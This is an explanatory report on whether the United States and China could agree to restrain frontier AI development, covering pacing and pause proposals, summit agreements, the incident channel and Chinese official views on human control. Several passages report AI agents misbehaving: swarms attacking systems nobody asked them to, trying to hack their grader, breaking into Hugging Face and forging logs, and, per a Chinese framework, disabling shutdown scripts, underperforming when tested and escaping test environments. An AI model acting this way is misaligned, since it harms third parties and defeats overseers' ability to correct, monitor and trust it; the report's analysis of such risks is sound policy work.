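# Prospects for United States–China mutual restraint on frontier AI

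## What mutual restraint means and who could deliver it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments see a lead in AI as a source of wealth and power. Mutual restraint on frontier AI would mean both states accept a limit on AI development or use that each would otherwise exceed. By early December 2026, their officials were discussing AI risks, but neither government had agreed to slow its own developers.

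Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to scientific research. Because the frontier moves, a limit on it has to be tied to something measurable, such as test scores or an amount of compute. Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train a model (produce it from data) and to run it for users (inference). US export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips, so the two countries would enter any negotiation over compute with unequal holdings.

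Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. But on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six companies signed that day, is therefore about AI in general.

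### Why some people want to slow down

The best models of late 2026 work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, and act on other computer systems, alone or in large groups. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, wrote in November that AI was overtaking people in one field after another (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The models also do a growing share of the work of building better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In an earlier essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this the main reason progress had sped up so sharply since the summer. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a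 more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. That is one executive's guess, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported agents breaking into other companies' systems. Supporters of a pause want to give alignment research, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, time to catch up. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

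### The forms restraint can take

From the cheapest to the most costly, the main forms are these:

| Form | What a state gives up | What the other state must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about shared risks | Officials' time and a little secrecy | Only what the other side chooses to share |
| Warning of serious AI incidents over a direct line (an incident channel) | The option of hiding an embarrassing failure | The warning, and some sign that silence means nothing happened |
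| Banning a particular use or behaviour (a red line) | That one use, even in a crisis | Conduct in areas that armies and spy agencies keep secret |
| Testing models before release | Time, and full control over launch dates | The tests, the results, and proof that the model on sale is the one the testers examined |
| Pacing: slowing development to an agreed rate | Some speed, and any lead that speed would have won | Training runs, unreleased models and the division of compute inside companies |
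| A pause: no training or improvement of models beyond an agreed level, for a fixed time or until a condition holds | All progress past that level while the pause lasts | That no company or secret state project is training past the level |
| A permanent ban | The later economic and military value of the technology, for good | The same as in a pause, indefinitely, while chips and methods improve |

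This order is approximate, since a testing regime whose officials can refuse a release might cost a company more than mild pacing would. The access each state needs to check the other's compliance rises more abruptly than the cost. For measures up to and including testing before release, each state can judge compliance largely by what the other's companies release. Pacing requires access inside the companies, because a developer can train a model and use it for AI research without ever releasing it, and a release test would miss that model.

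Some specialists think the two governments should stick to less demanding measures. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practice on matters such as cyber threats and weapons-related misuse, not an arms-control-style deal. They would exclude export controls from the discussion. The exchange would take place through official talks, known as track one. Experts who do not speak for their governments also meet, in what diplomats call track-two dialogue.

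Pacing has more variants than any other form of restraint. Amodei defines it as continuing to train models while taking long enough to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that companies have done so. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as moderating when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. The paper counts a temporary pause as the simplest version, during which companies might have to use all their compute to serve customers. A second option would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors would not have to argue about what counts as safety work. A third option would let companies use a model for AI research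 only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues prefer a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors estimating how much danger each company's work creates. They concede that this option needs more preparation and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it.

Nobody has settled which of these quantities a pacing rule should fix. In an exchange with his Carnegie Endowment colleague Scott Singer, Anton Leicht listed capability thresholds, the allocation of compute, and the split between serving current models and developing new ones as options. He said that most of the industry had yet to engage with the question in substance (Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by mid-September, asks the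 US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of the time. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that developers find hard stops of this kind unpalatable and that a gradual slowdown might be easier to coordinate. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal for a different reason. He argued that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so the time would have been wasted. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now. Even so, in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then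 build powerful AI first. Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from having the option of a temporary pause, as Philstar (2026) reported. The two positions are just about compatible, since someone can want the option of a pause and hope never to use it.

A pause gives up more than pacing but may be easier to check. A single training run above the permitted level would prove a breach of a pause, while a rule allowing 5% of compute for development requires someone to measure that share. Either way, the access would be intrusive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with read-only access to internal messages and work logs.

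### Three cases at the edge of the definition

A state that stops because it lacks chips isn't exercising restraint, since it has given up nothing it could have done. A Chinese promise not to train models larger than China's chips allow would not constrain Beijing until the chips improved. A state also isn't exercising restraint when another state slows it down without its agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that pacing in the United States alone would also hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (to train their own models on the outputs) and weaker methods to steal. If they are right, development would slow in both countries even though only the United States had accepted a limit.

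A company that slows down on its own makes a sacrifice. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission, and this autumn the company began working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. None of this bound a government or a rival. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leading American developers were coming to believe by late July that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single lab could slow down alone. Anthropic had warned in June that if only one company stopped, the others would race ahead, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded from this that a viable arrangement would need both the United States and China. A lone slowdown may still be useful practice for such an arrangement, since embedded evaluators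 are a small domestic version of what a foreign government would want to see.

Bans on a use that neither state wants are harder to classify. Suppose both governments promise never to let an AI model decide alone to launch a nuclear weapon, and neither had planned to. Strictly, this falls outside the definition, because neither would have exceeded the limit anyway. But what a government wants in calm times is a poor guide to what it will want in a crisis, when it has minutes to act and suspects that the other side has already automated its launch decisions. The promise becomes restraint once either government is tempted to break it. Until then, it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit on something it does want.

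### The developers

A pause would depend on the US and Chinese governments and a handful of companies, because few organisations can afford to train frontier models. The American developers that signed the September accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the chip designer Nvidia also signed (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft also builds models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model alarmed policymakers in Washington in July.

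A deal is easier to picture with so few companies involved, but every one of these companies would have to join. Leicht believes that if even one major developer defects, nearly all of the risk remains. Chinese companies also release many of their models openly for anyone to download and adapt. A pause on training would not remove those copies, so it could stop progress at the frontier without controlling what people do with the models just behind it.

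### Who can bind the American companies

The president has the quickest means of restraining US AI companies. In mid-2026 the Trump administration spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few published rules, and Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Lifland and colleagues argue that the government could already require companies to pace development, with essentially no preparation, though courts might disagree.

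Trump has so far preferred voluntary promises from companies. In the one-page September accord, which he called "morally binding", the companies agree to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others. He has also floated a ten-person board to police AI safety. Testing before release also depends on agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

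The next president can revoke a limit that rests only on presidential orders. Congress could make a limit more durable by passing a statute, or the Senate could do so by consenting to a treaty, which takes a two-thirds vote. But Leicht judged in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and in the same week House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, arguing that the country would lose its edge over China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Each company can bind itself to a limit, but a joint commitment is more difficult because antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down together.

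### Who can bind the Chinese companies

In China, the Communist Party's top leaders set the direction. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, told a study session of senior officials in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leadership's direction into policy. On June 29 a meeting under Premier Li Qiang called for better systems of testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this as a sign that Beijing was preparing to control model releases. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes most of the detailed rules. China has no comprehensive AI law, and the regulator and other agencies issue separate measures for particular technologies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends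 in China's AI Governance*.

In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Days later, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the proposed controls would cover handing over a model or installing it on servers overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Beijing can therefore make its developers seek permission before their technology leaves the country. Washington showed a comparable power over Anthropic in June. Neither government had publicly gone further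 and ordered companies to stop training by early December.

Responsibility for frontier AI is spread across many bodies in both countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts about nine American bodies with some role and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. China has about as many, including several ministries, the security services and the army. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan suggests that American negotiators deal with the internet regulator on mandatory testing and with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, on AI policy more broadly. Sheehan places He Lifeng, a member of the Party's Politburo, above both. He Lifeng already deals with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on economic questions.

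Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, according to the Center for American Progress. Within a week, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering. Singer suspects that Beijing's answer reflects the state of US–China relations more than a settled view, and that it could change if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. It is therefore unclear whether either state would join a limit if it believed the other would keep it, and what proof it would need to believe that.

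## What the two governments have agreed at summits

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI at five meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Most of their agreements were for officials to hold talks. They also promised a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents and affirmed that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons.

### Talks under Biden

When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023, the two governments agreed to open formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the outcomes over the next year and a half were modest.

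American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the North American department of China's foreign ministry, chaired for China. The United States sent two co-chairs, Seth Center from the State Department and Tarun Chhabra from the White House's National Security Council. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the meeting produced very limited consensus and no material outcome.

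Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two delegations wanted different things. The Chinese foreign ministry, supported by four technical and planning agencies, treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated talks on climate. The Americans came to manage the risks of a particular technology. If this reading is right, it helps explain why the talks produced so little, since the Chinese side would have achieved its main aim just by holding them.

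In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that the Chinese press release indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow, but it apparently never took place. Asia Society counts Geneva as the only earlier attempt at such a dialogue and writes that the channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of its staffing.

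Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer result in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ahead of the 2026 talks, Asia Society still described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The Lima statement is a red line because it rules out one use of AI altogether, but it covers only the decision whether to launch. Before that decision, sensors have to detect an attack, analysts have to judge whether it is real, and officers have to prepare options. Afterwards, someone has to transmit the order. The statement leaves room for AI in all of these steps. If a leader has only a few minutes to decide and knows only what an AI system has shown them, their control over the decision is largely formal.

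At least some Chinese specialists would not want the restriction to cover the whole process. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. It wants both sides to consider the possible benefits of AI there as well, and to look for red lines that each could accept.

### Beijing, May 2026

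Trump's trip in May was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated May 17, opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. The leaders also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, two standing bodies for economic disputes.

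Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced, in answer to a question at a daily briefing, that the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. In the remarks Xinhua reported, he did not give a date or name an agency.

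The May summit produced a promise to talk. Biden and Xi had made the same promise in 2023, and their aides had renewed it in 2024.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

By early September, American officials hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had floated asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information about threats. They also planned to complain about Chinese companies distilling American models. Sources told Chen (2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*) that Chinese officials kept stressing the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

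That same week both governments endorsed the Carolina Principles, which run counter to restraint because they discourage regulation aimed specifically at AI. The principles came out of a meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, where the United States urged members to avoid making rules for AI. China may have signed out of courtesy before a summit, but the document is one of the few on AI that both governments have endorsed.

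The AI talks took place on September 20 at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

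Chen's sources had expected talks devoted exclusively to AI, but AI became one item in the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva. The new arrangement has a clear advantage over the old one because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

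Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published the results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet at length. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists China's eight items, of which AI is the seventh.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
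|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Direct line | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

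Apart from the name, the two versions are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's text does not support this, and Beijing still writes "AI" in its own statements. Both governments probably mean AI in general. But if an official later read "SI incidents" in the older sense, as incidents involving systems far more capable than people, the term would exclude most of the accidents that have actually happened.

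The Chinese text also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum isn't specific to AI, but it could matter if an AI accident looked like an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating.

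### The incident channel

The direct line is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, and the public knows very little about it. After the New York talks, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). He presented it as a means of communication, not anything like a treaty. China's first public account mentioned AI only in general terms, but within a week Beijing had endorsed the direct line in the summit text.

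On October 3, a week after that endorsement, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and believed that Beijing would agree, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). He may have been referring to the working details. If not, the two governments had settled less in September than they seemed to have.

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In an interview on "The Axios Show", which Brown reported, Bessent said that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. In November he described the channel as a way for each country to report serious incidents involving its own models. These descriptions overlap, but a rule would have to choose between them, as several events of 2026 show:

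- In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, and forged logs to hide what they had done. An American company's agents had attacked another American company. Washington could reasonably call that a domestic matter, and Beijing could just as reasonably want to know whether the next target might be Chinese.
- In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The victim was a third country, which the US–China channel would not reach at all.
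- Bessent himself brought up a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The model and the data were Chinese and the recipient was American, so it is hard to say who should have warned whom.

Openly released models make the problem worse. A criminal group can download a Chinese model and run it on rented servers in another country, and Beijing may learn of the resulting attack no sooner than Washington does. A government also can't give prompt warning of an incident its companies haven't noticed or reported. A working channel would therefore need reporting rules within each country as well as a line of communication between the two governments.

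Two months after Bessent's proposal, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the channel follows the structure of the dialogue, it will connect the US Treasury with a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy. They could pass on a message quickly but would need other agencies to interpret it.

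Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche accepts the comparison up to a point. But he thinks the United States and China have neither shared criteria for when to give notice nor a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

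If an American company's agents escaped from a test and started probing a Chinese power company's network, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers. Washington could call to explain that nobody had ordered it, but it might make the same call if it had ordered the attack and wanted to delay China's response. To tell the difference, Beijing would need evidence such as the agents' logs, which the American company might be unwilling to hand over. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even those.

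Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose placing an AI incident channel inside a standing forum. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, its scope is narrow, and both sides see some value in it. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An incident channel would be most useful during periods of tension like that one, when Beijing was refusing to meet.

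The channel is so far only a promise to warn of serious incidents, which is the second least demanding class of restraint. Neither text requires the governments to report incidents, so a government that receives no warning can't tell whether an incident has occurred.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the administration expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They were also setting up the direct channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but said the countries should have no illusions about their differences. China's September summary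 had not listed testing or human judgment as subjects for the dialogue.

Under Bessent's plan, American and Chinese specialists would compare methods for testing AI models. Neither government would have to test any particular model, show the results to the other, or hold back a model that failed, so for now the plan counts as talks rather than an agreement to test. The exchange would still be worth having, because two governments that later wanted a common release test would need to agree on how to measure danger.

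Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The agenda also included Taiwan, trade and drugs, so they can't have gone into much detail on AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and had agreed that they both had a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, adding that they had not discussed how to define "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump said only that they had agreed on their interest and that they both thought guardrails would be good. On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of the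 technology.

Bessent, who had travelled to Shenzhen, went further in a CNBC interview the next day. He counted an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he described its content in different ways. At one point he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". At others he limited the rule to major military actions, saying that neither side should launch one without a human involved.

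Bessent's versions would place very different limits on drones. A rule that people must be involved in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule that applies only to launching major operations would let a general approve an attack in the morning and leave thousands of drones to pick targets for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since a person who merely receives a notice is arguably involved. Any of Bessent's versions would cover a nuclear launch, so Trump would in effect have adopted the position Biden took in Lima.

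China's readout supports neither account. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, contains one sentence from Xi on AI. In it, he says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not describe this as something they have agreed. The report does not mention guardrails or the military use of AI. The concrete new commitment it attributes to both leaders is to draw up an action plan for bilateral relations, which it does not link to AI.

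The Chinese text keeps the two leaders' different terms. Xi speaks of artificial intelligence (人工智能), while Trump calls for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能). At least in Beijing's account, Trump treated the subject as an area of business, like farm goods and energy.

China's silence on the military point may mean little, because readouts are selective and Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons. Xi and Trump may well have exchanged a sentence or two that Bessent fairly remembered as agreement. But China published the September understanding between the two militaries within a day, so it does not avoid military subjects on principle. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

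It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no separate date for it. Yonhap had assumed in September that the "next exchange" meant the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If the leaders' conversation counts, the session happened and covered human control and undefined guardrails. If the session was meant to be a working meeting on testing methods and alerts, there is no good public evidence either way. The dialogue compares poorly with the Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on November 13. China's commerce ministry announced that meeting within the week.

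### What the results have cost

None of these results has visibly stopped either government from doing something it wanted to do.

| Result | Form of restraint | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Talking | Officials' time |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Red line on the decision to use nuclear weapons | None visible |
| AI dialogue, agreed in May and September 2026 | Talking | Officials' time |
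| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warning, once it works | None until one side has something embarrassing to report |
| Exchange of testing methods, expected by Bessent | Talking | Perhaps a little technical secrecy |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | None that anyone can identify | None |
| Human involvement in major military action, on Bessent's account | Red line, if China confirms it | Depends on the meaning of "major" and "involved" |

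The military understanding is the most likely of these to require a sacrifice later. Both armed forces have reasons to automate, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. A strict version would therefore forbid something commanders might badly want in a war. Bessent's defence of the agreement suggests he does not have a strict version in mind. He told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", and argued in the same interview that American companies had to keep their technological lead.

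Beijing's one concession, which involved no restraint on AI, was to enter the AI talks without getting chip export controls onto the agenda. It then went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting even though Washington had tightened those controls three days earlier. China evidently wanted the talks enough to accept them on American terms, which may help in a harder negotiation.

Some specialists think it is right to start with commitments that require little of either side. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. The consultant George Chen told Sedensky that the notification mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. Some progress since the Geneva talks supports this view. Those talks ended with no agreement, and two years later the governments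 had at least agreed on a channel. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, they have also broadened a statement about nuclear weapons to cover major military action generally.

Small steps may take the place of larger ones. Leaders want something to announce at a summit, and a dialogue on AI commits them to almost nothing. If Chinese officials wanted the talks chiefly as a result for the summit, as Chen's sources suggest, they had it by September 26. An American president under pressure to do something about AI can point to the same dialogue. Each announcement then relieves some of the pressure that might have produced a real limit. Negotiators who avoid subjects that would affect the race also learn very little about whether the other side would accept a limit that did affect it. The steps have not reliably built on one another, either. The governments agreed to talk in 2023, 2024 and twice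 in 2026, and the channel they opened in Geneva lapsed after one meeting.

The second case looks somewhat stronger on the evidence so far, mostly because so little has carried over from one step to the next. The incident channel could change that. An agreement to pause would need officials in each capital who could ask about a suspicious event and get an answer the same day. A staffed channel with a written threshold would give the two governments some practice at this, while another statement about human control would not. The leaders' next chance to name the staff and set the threshold is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

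## What China means by keeping AI under human control

When Xi Jinping said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, he was repeating a phrase Chinese officials had used for three years. The foreign ministry included it in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023, and other officials have used it in speeches, safety guidelines and Party commentary. Most of what officials have written around the phrase is about building safeguards while development continues, though a foreign listener could take it as a promise to stop if humans start to lose control.

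### Whose words count

Foreign commentators often quote a Chinese professor, a ministry spokesman and Xi as if each of them were "China". Their standing is very different. Roughly, from the most authoritative to the least:

1. Xi's own words. Ministries and companies have to fit their plans to these, although he usually speaks generally enough to leave them plenty of room.
2. Articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The byline matters a good deal. An article under Xi's name is policy, while one by an outside expert is an opinion the Party is content for its officials to read.
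3. Statements and rules from ministries and regulators, who apply the leadership's line and seldom set it.
4. Advisers, meaning scientists and policy scholars who may brief leaders but can't commit them to anything.
5. Company leaders. They speak only for their firms, but those are the firms that would have to stop.

This ranks statements by their strength as evidence of policy. A regulator's binding rule can still change a company's behavior more in the short term than a speech by Xi can.

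### How the warnings developed

In the 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It also objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the ministry asked for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Both texts appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Neither text contains a limit on how far or how fast anyone may develop AI, and in the 2025 plan the ministry urged countries to build more data centres.

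Between the two, in April 2025, Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. He said AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also told the officials to make China self-reliant in AI and to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. Some of his subordinates have stressed speed. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, cited Xi's two Politburo sessions on AI in a *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, to support the point that faster development was a strategic question for China.

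The warnings in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee drafts under China's internet regulator, have grown sharper each year. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traced the changes. In the first edition, of September 2024, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control. In the second edition, a year later, they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle concerned threats to human survival.

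The third edition from the committee (TC260), *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), treated some of this as already happening. It said that AI already showed a self-accelerating trend, with models optimising and recursively improving themselves, and called for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction outran people's ability to foresee and control it. It also described reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, played down their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into real systems.

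That passage on speed is the closest the official texts come to giving a reason for slowing down. But the next page calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and calls for regulators to leave room for error when companies try new things.

Two months earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi had said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. The measures he listed were laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much the same as those he had given the Politburo. The third framework then copied his sentence almost word for word. Regulators are therefore unlikely to raise the idea of a slowdown before Xi does, so his statements are the place to look for early signs that Beijing is moving towards one.

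### The *Qiushi* article

The strongest warning in a Party outlet came on November 16, 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. An article in *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). An intelligence explosion is runaway recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system builds a better successor faster than the last. Some Chinese readers take the article's term, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

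According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also reports reasons for caution: the article can be read as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it contains no call for a slowdown.

Other writers in *Qiushi*'s publications took different positions in the months before. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or judgment of its own in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Red Flag Manuscript*. Yang thought panic about machines replacing people could lead China into strategic misjudgment. In July, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong concluded that more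 and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but wrote that the answer was "决不是" (certainly not) to refuse to develop or use AI, and that governance should speed up instead.

These pieces went from dismissal to alarm in five months, but they had different writers and ran in outlets of different rank, so they may only show the range of opinion the Party tolerates rather than a trend. The November article matters most because it ran in the journal itself. It would matter far more if Xi or the State Council repeated its warning, but neither had publicly done so by early December.

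### What control consists of

Regulators mostly treat control as a property of a system in use. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The third framework raises similar concerns about whether operators can still direct and interrupt a model, and whether safety tests still work on a model that detects it is being tested.

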